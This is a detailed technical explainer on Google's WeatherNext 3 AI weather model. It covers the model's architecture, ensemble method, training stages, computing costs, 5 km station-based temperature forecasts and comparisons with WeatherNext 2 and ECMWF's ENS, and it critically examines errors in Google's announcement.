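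The announcement also describes the overall picture as "roughly five times sharper" than WeatherNext 2's. The grid is five times finer only for the two station-trained variables, temperature and dewpoint. It is 2.5 times finer for the other surface variables and unchanged for the upper atmosphere. Rasp and colleagues add that WeatherNext 2 did not forecast dewpoint, so temperature is the only existing variable with a fivefold improvement. Google's benchmark page describes the change more accurately as "up to 5×" and lists the 5 km and 10 km grids separately.

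Google's *Release notes* list "hourly updates out to 15 days", but 20 of the 24 daily runs forecast only two days ahead. The notes give the launch date as 31 August 2026, three days before the announcement.

Two other errors could mislead users of the data. Google's catalogue page for the 5 km dataset mentions forecasts of clear-sky radiation, the sunlight that would reach the ground if there were no clouds. Rasp and colleagues trained the network to predict it but did not release the forecasts, because they were much less accurate than expected. Google's instructions for switching from WeatherNext 2 also list old names for dewpoint and total cloud cover, but according to the paper, WeatherNext 2 did not have these variables.

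### WeatherNext 3 beside its predecessor and ENS

The next table compares what users receive from each model. For WeatherNext 2, it shows the six-hourly data that Open-Meteo, which redistributes weather forecasts, describes as the model's native output. The ENS figures come from ECMWF's current product pages and its 2020 catalogue, which has the full list of variables and levels.

| | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | ENS | WeatherNext 3 relative to ENS |
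|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal grid** | | | | |
| 2 m temperature | 5 km | 25 km | 9 km | Finer |
| 2 m dewpoint | 5 km | Not available | 9 km | Finer |
| Other surface variables | 10 km | 25 km, fewer variables | 9 km | Equal |
| Upper atmosphere | 25 km | 25 km | 9 km | Coarser |
| **Vertical levels** | | | | |
| Pressure levels | 13 | 13 | 21 | Coarser |
| **Surface time step** | | | | |
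| To hour 90 | 1 h | 6 h | 1 h | Equal |
| Hours 90 to 144 | 1 h | 6 h | 3 h | Finer |
| After hour 144 | 1 h | 6 h | 6 h | Finer |
| **Upper-air time step** | | | | |
| To hour 90 | 6 h | 6 h | 1 h | Coarser |
| Hours 90 to 144 | 6 h | 6 h | 3 h | Coarser |
| After hour 144 | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h | Equal |
| **Horizon** | | | | |
| 00 and 12 UTC runs | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | Equal |
| 06 and 18 UTC runs | 15 days | Up to 15 days | 6 days | Longer |
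| **Runs and members** | | | | |
| Runs per day | 24, of which 20 are short and surface-only | 4 | 4 | More |
| Members | 64 | 64 | 51 | More |

WeatherNext 3's 10 km grid is roughly equal in resolution to that of ECMWF's ENS. ECMWF delivers ENS either on a regular 0.1° grid, which has the same points as WeatherNext 3's, or on the model's own grid, which spreads its points more evenly over the globe. WeatherNext 3's points are 11 km apart at the equator, which is coarser than ECMWF's own grid, and get closer together towards the poles. Rasp and colleagues found ENS only at 0.25° on ECMWF's open-data service, so for people who rely on that service, WeatherNext 3's surface maps are 2.5 times finer.

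The length of ECMWF's 06 and 18 UTC forecasts is less certain. The user guide describes them as six days long but lists hour 72 as the last hour distributed, while the product page offers them to hour 144, the figure in the table. WeatherNext 3's forecasts from those start times are longer in either case.

WeatherNext 3 does not forecast wind gusts, visibility, snow depth or lightning at any resolution. ENS provides all four, among the more than 100 surface and other single-level quantities listed for it in ECMWF's catalogue. A road authority that needs to know whether precipitation will fall as freezing rain can get that from ENS, but not directly from WeatherNext 3's three precipitation estimates.

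ECMWF's list includes all 13 of WeatherNext 3's pressure levels and eight more, all above the 100 hPa level, at heights of more than about 16 km. Nearly all weather happens below that, so the gap matters less than the totals suggest. The horizontal grid and time step differ more. On the levels that both models provide, ENS has 6.4 times as many points and, for the first 90 hours, six times as many maps. For upper-air wind over the next three days, ENS therefore provides 38 times as many values per member as WeatherNext 3.

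## How does one network produce forecasts on several grids?

WeatherNext 3 calculates how the weather will develop on a processor mesh of 40,962 points spread over the globe. The points are about 120 km apart, much farther than on any grid Google publishes. For each six-hour step, the network condenses the weather from a 25 km grid and a 10 km grid onto the mesh, predicts how the weather will change, and passes the result back to both grids. A separate path bypasses the mesh to preserve fine detail. A finer output grid requires neither a finer mesh nor shorter steps, so it adds less computation than it would in a physics-based model.

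### One six-hour step

For a forecast that starts at midnight, the network takes in the analyses for 18:00 and midnight and twelve satellite images at hourly intervals. The 0.25° grid includes all the gridded variables, including those for the upper atmosphere. The 0.1° grid has finer versions of the surface variables, precipitation and satellite images. Both grids also include fixed information, such as the height of the ground and whether a point is land or sea.

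Each grid has its own encoder. A small neural network first turns the weather at each grid point into a list of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then sends information from each grid point to nearby mesh points and adds up what each mesh point receives.

Google builds the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Dividing every triangle into four, six times over, gives 40,962 corners. These corners do not crowd together near the poles as the points of a latitude–longitude grid do.

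Every mesh point now has two lists of numbers, one from each grid, and the network adds them number by number. Rasp and colleagues chose this design to combine data of different resolutions without first converting it to a common grid.

Next, a graph transformer with 32 layers calculates how the weather changes. Each layer updates the list at every mesh point using the lists at surrounding points, weighting some more than others depending on their contents. Over all the layers, information about an approaching front can spread far across the mesh. Decoders then pass the results back to each grid, and another small network converts the list at each grid point into temperatures, winds and other values.

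The mesh alone could not hold the detail of a 10 km map. The 0.1° grid has about 158 points for every mesh point. Each grid point supplies 12 surface variables at two times and 11 satellite channels at twelve times, or 156 numbers. Each mesh point would have to fit about 25,000 numbers into a list of 1,024.

The network avoids this with a skip connection. The encoder keeps an updated list for every grid point, and the network adds the decoded mesh results to that list. A point on the coast therefore keeps its own information about land, sea and ground height, while the mesh supplies the effect of an approaching front.

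The forecasts also keep fine detail because the network predicts changes for most variables instead of complete new values. If a valley is at 4.2 °C at midnight and the network predicts a change of −1.5 °C, the forecast for 06:00 is 2.7 °C. A neighbouring ridge at 1.0 °C with the same predicted change would stay 3.2 °C colder than the valley, even though the predicted change had no fine detail.

Neighbouring 10 km points in WeatherNext 3 influence each other only through the much coarser mesh, whereas each grid point in a physics-based model affects its neighbours directly. The mesh also leaves faint hexagonal patterns in some forecast maps.

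### From one step to fifteen days

A fifteen-day forecast repeats this process 60 times. Rasp and colleagues call each six-hour window an outer step. If W₁ is all the weather in the first window, W₂ the weather in the second, and so on, the probability of a whole forecast is a product of 60 factors:

p(W₁, …, W₆₀ | W₋₁, W₀) = p(W₁ | W₋₁, W₀) × p(W₂ | W₀, W₁) × … × p(W₆₀ | W₅₈, W₅₉)

The vertical bar means "given", and W₋₁ and W₀ are the two windows before the forecast begins. Every factor has the same form, so one network can learn to predict any window from the two before it. The formula assumes that the last twelve hours contain everything relevant to the next six, which is only approximately true because the inputs omit influences such as soil moisture.

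The network feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs for the next step. Rasp and colleagues call these fields autoregressive, and they include temperature, wind, cloud cover and satellite images. Other outputs, such as the station head's 5 km temperatures, are target-only, meaning the network does not feed them back in. An error in a target-only field at hour 6 has no effect on the forecast for hour 12, but an error in an autoregressive field can grow from step to step.

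Satellite-based precipitation estimates arrive too late to use at the start of a forecast, so the network has to begin without them and can use its own predictions from then on. To prepare it for this, Google blanked out such inputs in 90% of training cases, as if the forecast had just begun. In another 2% it supplied only what would be available at the second step, and in the remaining 8% it supplied everything.

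Feeding outputs back in also made values at some points increasingly unrealistic during a forecast. Google's researchers traced this to variables with natural limits. For example, a network can predict cloud cover of 103% and then have to start the next step from a value that never occurred in training. Before each new step, the program now keeps cloud cover between 0 and 100% and prevents humidity, sunlight and precipitation from falling below zero.

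### How one set of random numbers produces a whole forecast

The same two windows of weather can lead to different outcomes because they describe the atmosphere incompletely. An ensemble has to represent this uncertainty, but adding random errors separately at each grid point would produce speckled maps instead of plausible weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Functional Generative Network, which adds randomness to the network's calculations instead of to the weather maps. Google used this method in WeatherNext 2 and kept it for WeatherNext 3.

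The randomness enters through the normalisation layers, which occur throughout the network and keep its internal numbers in a manageable range. Such a layer takes a list, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. In a Functional Generative Network, the rescaling and shifting depend on a set of random numbers called the noise vector:

new value = a(z) × (old value − mean) / standard deviation + b(z)

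Here z is the noise vector, and a and b are functions that the network learns. For each ensemble member and each outer step, the program draws a new z and uses it everywhere on the globe. In effect, each draw produces a slightly different network, and one version might deepen storms a little faster than another. Since the whole map comes from the same version, a storm's pressure, wind and rain tend to be consistent with each other.

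WeatherNext 2 produced about 87 million values at each step, but its noise vector had only 32 numbers, so the ensemble members could differ from one another in only 32 independent ways at each step. Alet and colleagues think this restriction encourages realistic maps, because the easiest way for the network to get the uncertainty right at every location is to learn how the locations vary together.

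This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for every location could score perfectly at each one and still produce nonsense when the results were combined into a map. They therefore tested averages and maximum values over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across. Their model's CRPS was better than that of GenCast, Google's earlier ensemble model, by 8.7% for the averages and 7.5% for the maximums. GenCast was trained on whole maps, so this is good evidence that the restriction works at those scales. The tests did not cover patterns smaller than 120 km, which matter most for a 10 km grid.

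ECMWF's AI ensemble also uses noise in its normalisation layers, but the noise differs from place to place. According to Alet and colleagues, this adds variation at small scales, which their own method avoids.

### What the network learns to minimise

During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting point with different noise vectors. The training program compares both with what happened, using the fair version of CRPS. With only two members, x₁ and x₂, and an actual value y, the formula becomes:

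fair CRPS = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|)

This is zero when y lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from y to the nearer one. If the temperature turns out to be 17 °C, forecasts of 14 and 18 °C score 0, and forecasts of 14 and 16 °C score 1.

Over many training examples, the network scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the true range of possibilities. Forecasts that differ too widely score worse because the network draws the two noise vectors independently, so both forecasts often miss on the same side, and by a lot. If training used only a single forecast per example, the network would learn to predict a middle value with no spread.

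Each training step combines errors in many variables on several grids. Google first scales most variables to a comparable size, then averages each variable's error over its own points and times and multiplies that average by a weight. Without the separate averages, the 0.1° grid would count 6.2 times as much as the 0.25° grid because it has more points, and weather stations would hardly count.

Temperature on pressure levels has a weight of 1 before an adjustment for the level. Temperature at 2 m has a weight of 0.5 on each grid, and each component of the wind at 10 m and 100 m has a weight of 0.025. An error in 2 m temperature therefore counts 20 times as much as a wind error of the same scaled size. Google's own precipitation estimate has a weight of 0.75.

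Scoring each point separately tended to leave individual ensemble members too wet or too dry, or too cloudy or too clear, over the whole globe. Google's researchers fixed this by also scoring the global average of each affected variable, at 0.3 times the variable's normal weight. They left the global score out for the station head because it made the mesh patterns worse.

### Why the ensemble also uses dropout

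The noise vector represents uncertainty about the weather, but the network itself may also be wrong because it learned from a limited number of years. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. For WeatherNext 2, Google trained four copies of the network from different random starting values (seeds), and each copy produced a quarter of the ensemble. Their forecasts disagreed where the copies had learned different things. WeatherNext 3 is larger and has only two seeds, so Google needed another source of variety in the ensemble.

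Its solution, epistemic dropout, randomly switches off some of the network's internal connections or values. During training, both forecasts in a pair have the same ones switched off. When the trained model forecasts, each ensemble member gets its own random selection at every step.

This difference between training and use is deliberate. A network usually makes smaller errors on weather it trained on than on new weather, so it learns to produce too little spread for new weather. If the two training forecasts used different dropout selections, the resulting disagreement would supply part of the spread, and the network would learn to rely less on the noise vector. With a shared selection, the noise vector has to provide all the spread in training, and dropout adds more in real forecasts.

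Rasp and colleagues say this was important for preserving the ensemble's spread, but they report no comparison with and without it. WeatherNext 3's members still differ too little in their forecasts of tropical cyclone strength, and generally less than WeatherNext 2's, possibly because the larger network overfits the cyclone data.

### Learning on coarse maps first

To save computation, Google left the 0.1° grid until late in the training. The table lists all the stages in order.

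| What the network learned | Finest grid | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in 12-hour steps | 1° | 400,000 |
| Weather in 6-hour steps | 1° | 100,000 |
| Finer weather maps | 0.25° | 32,000 |
| Tropical cyclones | 0.25° | 25,000 |
| Surface weather on the finest grid | 0.1° | 8,000 |
| Chains of two to seven forecast steps | 0.1° | 9,000 |
| Station readings, first part | 0.1° | 12,000 |
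| Chains of eight forecast steps | 0.1° | 1,000 |
| Station readings, second part | 0.1° | 4,000 |

About 85% of the 591,000 training steps used 1° maps, with points 111 km apart at the equator. The network can use what it learned from them on finer grids because it applies the same calculations at every point. None of its weights are tied to a particular point, so Google can replace 65,160 points with 6.5 million and keep the same weights.

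On a finer grid, more grid points send information to each mesh point, which would make the sums there much larger. Google divides these sums by a fixed factor to keep them at the level the network was trained on.

Starting the training at 1° greatly reduced the number of grid points the network had to process. Its two grids had about 130,000 points in total in the 1° stages and 7.5 million in the 0.1° stages. The network therefore processed almost as many points in the 8,000 steps of the first 0.1° stage as in all 500,000 steps at 1°. If training had started at 0.1°, it would have processed 58 times as many points in those first 500,000 steps.

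The order of the stages also lets Google update the model with little extra training. Until the last two stages, the network trained only on data up to the end of 2022. To produce a version with more recent data, Google repeats just the final 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the total. The first 1,000 of these make very small adjustments to the main network, and the last 4,000 train only the station head. The production model's main network therefore had only those 1,000 steps to learn from the weather of 2023 to mid-2026 and from data from ECMWF's newest model version, Cycle 50r1.

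### What the forecasts cost to compute

Each of WeatherNext 3's two seeds took about 6.7 days to train. Together they used 4.8 chip-years on TPUv4 chips and 8.9 on the newer TPU7x, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. On average, about 370 chips ran at once for each seed. Alet and colleagues report 490 chip-days for each of the four seeds in the model behind WeatherNext 2, or 5.4 chip-years in total. WeatherNext 3 used about two and a half times as much chip time, on partly different chips.

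The computing time needed for a forecast rose more steeply. One member of a fifteen-day WeatherNext 3 forecast takes 6.3 minutes on four TPUv5p chips, or about 25 chip-minutes. WeatherNext 2's underlying model needed just under one minute on one such chip. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that its 31 km AI model also runs in less than a minute on one graphics processor. WeatherNext 3's grids have about seven times as many points as WeatherNext 2's, which probably explains much of the increase. Longer lists, more layers and many more outputs also contribute.

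All 64 members take about 27 chip-hours. With 256 chips, Google could run them in parallel in 6.3 minutes. If compute time is proportional to forecast length, a day's four main runs and 20 shorter ones take about 180 chip-hours, equivalent to seven or eight chips running continuously.

A physics-based ensemble takes far more computing. *What if?* (Bauer, 2024) reports that each 9 km ENS member uses about 50 nodes of ECMWF's supercomputer, so 51 members need at least 2,550 nodes for about an hour. The supercomputer has 7,680 nodes, each a self-contained computer. It uses around 40 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*. Running a third of it for an hour would use about 1,500 kWh.

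| | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest grid | 5 km | 25 km | 9 km |
| One 15-day member | 25 chip-minutes | About 1 chip-minute | About 50 node-hours |
| Full ensemble | 27 chip-hours | About 1 chip-hour | At least 2,550 node-hours |
| Training | 13.7 chip-years | 5.4 chip-years | None |

Chips and nodes are different units, and Rasp and colleagues do not report energy use. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew one kilowatt, a WeatherNext 3 run would use 27 kWh, about 1/55 of the estimate for ENS.

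This saving is much smaller than the one people often quote for AI models. ECMWF says that its AI ensemble uses about 1,000 times less energy than its physics-based one, but that compares a 31 km model with a 9 km one. Halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model takes roughly eight times as much computing, so by the same scaling, a 31 km ensemble would need about 41 times less computing than a 9 km one. On equal grids, the AI ensemble would therefore use only about 25 times less energy.

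Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimated that AI models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over a year of use, even when training is included. Their conclusion applies to low-resolution forecasts, however, and WeatherNext 3 is an example of how quickly energy use can rise on finer grids.

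The figures for WeatherNext 3 also leave out the analysis it starts from. According to ECMWF's *ITT380 Benchmarking* (2025), producing analyses takes half of the centre's operational computing. An AI model that relies on these analyses avoids running the physics-based forecast but still depends on the computing used to produce them.

As grids become finer, the computation an AI model needs can grow more slowly than a physics-based model's. If Google halved WeatherNext 3's grid spacing but kept the same mesh and six-hour steps, computation on the grids would quadruple and computation on the mesh would stay the same. The total would therefore rise less than fourfold, compared with eightfold for a physics-based model. Accurate forecasts might require a finer mesh, which would reduce this advantage.

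Physics-based centres have had to wait for new computers to make such changes. ECMWF says its current computer made the 2023 refinement of the ENS grid possible. It had planned an 11 km grid but chose 9 km after tests showed that the computer could run it, according to ECMWF's *How to optimise the computing aspects of numerical weather forecasts*. Going from 9 km to about 1 km would take more than 100 times as much computing power, by Bauer's estimate, and he does not expect the next generations of supercomputers to make that practical.

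ECMWF's plans for its next computer reflect the difference. It asked suppliers to prepare for tests of both physics-based and AI models on a 4 km grid. Provisionally, the test of a time-critical forecast has 12 physics-based members, and the AI test has 100. The physics-based part of the new machine needs to be only 1.5 times as powerful as the present one. Once a supplier meets that minimum, extra AI performance counts for more in the score.

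## Where do the 5 km temperature and humidity forecasts come from?

The 5 km forecasts come from the station head, a small network at the end of WeatherNext 3 that Google trained to predict weather-station readings. The head takes the main network's internal description of the weather on the 10 km grid, adds a place's height and whether it is land or sea, and calculates the temperature and dewpoint there. Most of the extra detail therefore comes from terrain maps. In 2024, at stations left out of its training, the head's temperature error was up to 40% lower than ENS's. But weather services routinely correct ENS with station readings too, and by a rough estimate this would reduce the lead to 24–30%.

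### From a 10 km grid to any point

In simplified form, the equation that Rasp and colleagues give for the station head is:

v(s, t) = F( Interp(C(G), s), m(h, l, t) )

Here s is a place, t is a time, and v is the forecast temperature and dewpoint for that place and time.

G is the network's internal information on the 10 km grid. Each grid point has two lists of 1,024 numbers, one from before the network adds the results from the processor mesh and one from after. C is a four-layer convolutional network that combines the numbers at each point with those at neighbouring points and reduces them to a list of 768. Neighbouring 10 km points therefore influence each other directly in the station head, as well as through the mesh.

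Interp estimates the list at place s from the four surrounding grid points, giving closer points more weight. If s is 30% of the way from the western points to the eastern ones and 40% of the way from the southern points to the northern ones, the weights are 42% for the south-western point, 18% for the south-eastern, 28% for the north-western and 12% for the north-eastern.

A small network, m, turns the height h, the land-or-sea value l and the time t into another 768 numbers. The time t runs from −1 at the start of the six-hour outer step to 0 at its end, so 13:00 is −5/6 in the step from 12:00 to 18:00. The final network, F, calculates the temperature and dewpoint from the two lists of numbers.

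The head accepts any place and any moment within the outer step, because nothing in the equation depends on a 5 km grid. Google chose to query it every 0.05° and every full hour. It could also query it for 13:20 at a single airport, or every 0.01°, which would give 648 million points instead of 26 million. Rasp and colleagues found that querying the head at the exact location of each station changed the scores only marginally.

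A quarter of the 5 km points coincide with 10 km points, and the others blend the values of two or four neighbours, so the denser grid alone adds no information about the weather. Any detail finer than 10 km has to come from the height and the land-or-sea value, because the head receives no other local information. A town centre and a field 3 km away at the same height will therefore get almost the same forecast, even on a still night when the town stays warmer.

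### What a difference in height does

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) adjusted ECMWF forecasts for British weather stations by a standard rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. At that rate, a mountain hut at 1,400 m would be 5.2 °C colder than a village 4 km away at 600 m.

If two places fall in the same 10 km grid box, with an average height of 950 m and a temperature of 5.0 °C, the unadjusted forecast is 5.0 °C for both. On a 5 km grid, they might fall in separate boxes with average heights of 700 m and 1,300 m.

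| Height used | Village | Hut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 km box at 950 m | 5.0 °C | 5.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Two 5 km boxes at 700 m and 1,300 m | 6.6 °C | 2.7 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Actual heights | 7.3 °C | 2.1 °C | 5.2 °C |

The 5 km grid captures three quarters of the difference in this example. It misses the rest because Google's published forecasts use the average height of each 5 km box, although the head learned from exact station heights. Users who need a forecast for a place much higher or lower than its surroundings may still need to correct it for height.

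The standard rate fails on nights when cold air collects in valleys. For the Met Office's 2 km model, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues calculated the rate each time from the surrounding grid points, and allowed it to range from a fall of 10 °C per kilometre to a rise of 30 °C per kilometre.

The station head does not use a fixed rate either. Because F receives the height along with a description of the weather, it can learn that height has a different effect on a windy afternoon than on a calm, clear night. Applying the standard height correction hardly changed the head's scores, which suggests that the head has learned the usual effect of height. Rasp and colleagues do not report separately how the head performs when valleys are colder than the slopes above them.

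### The readings it learned from

Google combined three collections of surface readings:

- METAR, with about 5,000 weather stations at airports around the world
- Mesonet, a group of dense regional networks that had about 15,000 stations in 2024, mostly in Europe and North America
- ICOADS, with readings from ships and buoys, about 3,000 an hour on average in 2024

The readings go back to June 2001, but the 10 km maps that the head relies on start in 2016. Rasp and colleagues describe all three collections as training data, although they mention only METAR in their list of training stages.

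The rest of the network stayed fixed while the head trained, so WeatherNext 3 learned from the readings how to convert a given weather situation into a local temperature, but they did not affect how it predicts that situation.

To remove faulty readings from the training data, Google discarded any that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C. This rule probably removed some correct readings. A valley floor 800 m below the average height of its ERA5 grid box would normally be about 5.2 °C warmer than the ERA5 value. Unless Google adjusted for height first, which the paper does not mention, the head would have trained on few readings from ordinary days in such a valley. Google did not apply the rule to the test data, so the scores include these cases.

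The uneven distribution of stations is a larger problem. Training averages the error over all available readings, so a region with a thousand stations has a hundred times the influence of a region with ten. Early versions of the head had strong biases in places with few readings, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans.

To fix this, Google added pseudo-stations. For each hour of training data, it picked a new set of 2,000 random locations and filled in temperature and dewpoint from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data, as if each location had a station. If the locations are evenly spread, there is one for every 255,000 km², roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Pseudo-stations make up about 8% of the readings if every real station reports hourly.

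Rasp and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the biases without making the forecasts worse at held-out stations. But the pseudo-station data come entirely from the analysis or reanalysis and include its errors. Where there are no real stations nearby, the head therefore learns largely to reproduce the data that station training was meant to improve on.

### How accurate were the forecasts in 2024?

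Google left a random 5% of METAR and Mesonet stations out of training and used the roughly 250 METAR stations among them for its main test. The test covered forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC throughout 2024, using a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data up to the end of 2023. Rasp and colleagues adjusted the temperatures from ENS and WeatherNext 2 for height, but not those from WeatherNext 3's station head.

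At short lead times, the station head's CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. The improvement over ENS was similar for relative humidity, which WeatherNext 2 does not forecast. The head's temperature forecasts were also better than WeatherNext 3's own 10 km forecasts. Both use the same main network, so this improvement must come from the station readings and the local height.

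The 10 km temperatures had an unusually large error in the first hours of the forecast. Rasp and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the analysis and the station readings. At the start of a forecast, the ensemble members are all close to the analysis, so if the analysis is two degrees too warm for a station, nearly every member is too. The score improves as the members spread out. The station head avoids much of this error because it learned how station readings relate to the analysis.

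Rasp and colleagues also checked whether the head had merely memorised its training stations. ENS and WeatherNext 2 were not fitted to station readings, yet both had slightly larger errors at the training stations than at the held-out ones. The training stations must therefore have been slightly harder to forecast by chance. The head's temperature error was almost the same in both groups, so it did have a small advantage at the stations it was trained on. That advantage was only a few percent, too small to explain a 40% lead.

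Most of these ENS forecasts, covering more than ten months of the test, were made before a November 2024 upgrade that ECMWF says reduced large temperature errors in the ensemble. In a six-week live test in 2026 with newer versions of the models, the station head also did better than other AI forecasts.

### How would a corrected ENS compare?

Rasp and colleagues compared a forecast trained on station readings with an ENS forecast corrected only for height. Few weather services would give the public a forecast for a town with no other correction. Services first apply statistical post-processing, in which they compare past forecasts with past readings, work out the typical errors and correct new forecasts accordingly. Glahn and Lowry described an early version, model output statistics, in 1972. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge this long history but do not include a post-processed ENS in their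 test.

The standard method for ensembles is ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. For temperature, it replaces the members with a bell curve:

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Forecasters choose the four constants that give the lowest CRPS for past forecasts. If a is 0.8, b is 1, c is 1.5 and d is 1.2, an ensemble with a mean of 10 °C and a variance of 1 becomes a curve centred on 10.8 °C with a variance of 2.7. This corrects a cold bias and increases the standard deviation from 1 to 1.6 °C.

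Widening the forecast spread is often as important as correcting the mean. Lakatos (2026) examined two-day ECMWF ensemble forecasts for German stations in 2016 in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*. A range that should have contained 96% of temperature readings contained only about 60%. After correction with EMOS or a neural network, the range contained between 89% and 98%.

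Several studies have measured how much post-processing improves ECMWF's ensemble. In one of them, *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) corrected two-day temperature forecasts for about 500 German stations. A single EMOS formula for all stations reduced CRPS by 13%, and a separate formula for each station reduced it by 22%. A small neural network that also used other weather variables reduced it by 29% when trained on one year of data and by 33% when trained on nine.

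Those figures are for stations that the methods had trained on, so they are a poor comparison for Google's test. Lakatos kept 30 of 99 stations out of the training. The best single method reduced CRPS by 33% at the training stations and by 21% at the held-out stations.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts over all the world's land areas in 2022. Three days ahead, EMOS reduced the CRPS of ENS by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was 25% better than uncorrected ENS, so it also beat the corrected version. For record heat, however, EMOS reduced the share of records that were hotter than every ensemble member from between 39% and 45% to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2.

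These results allow a rough estimate of how the station head would compare with a post-processed ENS. If the head's error is 60% of the raw ENS error, and post-processing reduces the ENS error to 79% of its raw value, the head's error would be about 24% lower than that of the post-processed ENS (60/79 ≈ 0.76).

| Evidence for the gain from post-processing | Reduction in ENS error | Station head's remaining lead |
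|---|---|---|
| None, as in Google's test | 0% | 40% |
| World's land areas, against analyses (Wessel and colleagues) | 14% | 30% |
| German stations not used in training (Lakatos) | 21% | 24% |
| German stations used in training (Lakatos) | 33% | 10% |

The 14% is probably too low, because Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with analyses, which avoids the mismatch between a grid box and a thermometer. The 21% may be too high. The German forecasts came from a coarse 0.5° grid without a height correction, so post-processing also removed errors that Google's height correction had already removed from ENS. The estimate also combines different years and lead times. It supports a substantial lead for the station head at places without their own station, and a much smaller one where a weather service has years of readings.

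Post-processing would help WeatherNext 2 as well. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that, at British stations, it improved ECMWF's AI ensemble about as much as it improved physics-based ensembles. If it reduced WeatherNext 2's error by 21%, the station head's lead over that model would drop from 30% to 11%. Much of the progress between the two versions may therefore come from calibration that users could have added.

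Correction can change which model looks better. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was clearly more accurate for wind speed than its AI ensemble before correction, but that post-processing "drastically changes the picture".

The station head is itself a form of post-processing, because Google trained it on the output of a fixed main network. It has two practical advantages over a separate system. It works with the network's internal numbers, which may contain useful information that the published temperatures and winds do not, and it covers the whole globe without further work by the user. ECMWF's ecPoint, which Hewson and Pillosu described in 2021, also post-processes forecasts for places without stations. It sorts forecasts by weather situation and adjusts them using readings taken worldwide in each situation.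 ECMWF has used it mainly for rainfall, so it is not readily comparable for temperature.

### Places far from any station

Google's announcement calls the 5 km forecasts "particularly vital" for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, where high-resolution regional models have been too expensive. The 2024 test provides little evidence about accuracy in the parts of those regions with few stations.

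One reason is that Google chose the held-out stations at random, so the nearest neighbour of any held-out station had a 95% chance of being in the training data. In Europe or North America, that neighbour may be only a few kilometres away and have much the same climate. The test therefore measures how well the head fills small gaps in a dense network, not how well it predicts temperature and humidity in a Congo Basin village hundreds of kilometres from the nearest station.

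Lakatos's results from Germany show that a method's accuracy at the stations used to fit it can overstate its accuracy elsewhere. An EMOS method that fitted a separate formula to each station reduced CRPS by 31% at those stations, but by only 3% when the formulas were transferred to other stations. Methods that learned one set of rules for all stations, as the station head does, lost much less accuracy. Still, a network that connected nearby stations without considering their height did badly on the Feldberg, a 1,490 m mountain in the Black Forest. Giving the station head the height of each place should help it avoid this error, as long as the relationship it learned elsewhere also holds at that place.

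The average score also depends on which stations are in the test. *COBASE* (2025), a study of post-processing methods, reports that the same method had a temperature CRPS of 0.57 °C at De Bilt in the Dutch lowlands and 1.47 °C at Rauris in the Austrian Alps. All the stations in Google's main test are at airports, which need flat, open ground, so the test includes few ridges or narrow valleys. Rasp and colleagues don't give separate station scores by continent or type of terrain.

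Even the main forecasts vary in quality by region. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 beat ENS almost everywhere on land except in part of western Central Africa. They compared the forecasts with analyses, which are less certain where observations are scarce. The station head cannot easily correct a poor forecast of the weather situation, and where observations are scarce it also has few local readings to train on.

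Individual members of the station head's ensemble can be too warm or too cold worldwide and jump every six hours. Rasp and colleagues found that ensemble statistics such as the median are largely free of these artefacts except in Antarctica, where they describe the station head as "badly constrained" because of the lack of observations. Pseudo-stations evidently did not solve this problem.

Google says users may still need to correct biases if their work requires close agreement with surface readings. A few months of readings from a cheap thermometer on a farm in Kenya would be a better measure of the 5 km forecast's accuracy there than the global score is. A stronger general test would be to train the head without any stations from a large region, such as East Africa, and then compare its forecasts with those stations' readings. Google has the data for this test, but the paper doesn't report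 one.

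## How does WeatherNext 3 forecast in hourly steps and refresh every hour?

WeatherNext 3 is hourly in two ways. Its surface forecasts advance in one-hour steps because the network predicts all six hours of each outer step in a single pass. Google also starts a new forecast every hour, using satellite images to update a starting state that is several hours old. Physics-based models have long provided hourly steps. Hourly starts are much rarer among global models, though at least one physics-based model has had them since 2019.

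### Six hours in a single pass

For each point on the 10 km grid, the network's output stage produces six temperatures per pass. In the outer step from 12:00 to 18:00, these are the hourly temperatures from 13:00 to 18:00. Rasp and colleagues treat each hour's value as a separate variable, called a channel, so the network handles the temperatures at 13:00 and 14:00 much as it handles temperature and wind.

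A physics-based model must calculate the weather at 13:00 before it can calculate the weather at 14:00. WeatherNext 3 calculates the six hours from 13:00 to 18:00 in parallel, so an error at 13:00 does not carry over to 14:00. The next step takes in only the 18:00 versions of the surface maps that the model learned from ECMWF data, such as temperature and wind. Errors in a fifteen-day forecast can therefore build up over only 60 steps, instead of the 360 needed to forecast one hour at a time.

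Hourly temperatures depend heavily on when the sun rises and sets. One of the network's inputs is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere in each hour, which depends only on the date, time and place, so the network doesn't have to infer sunrise and sunset from the weather maps.

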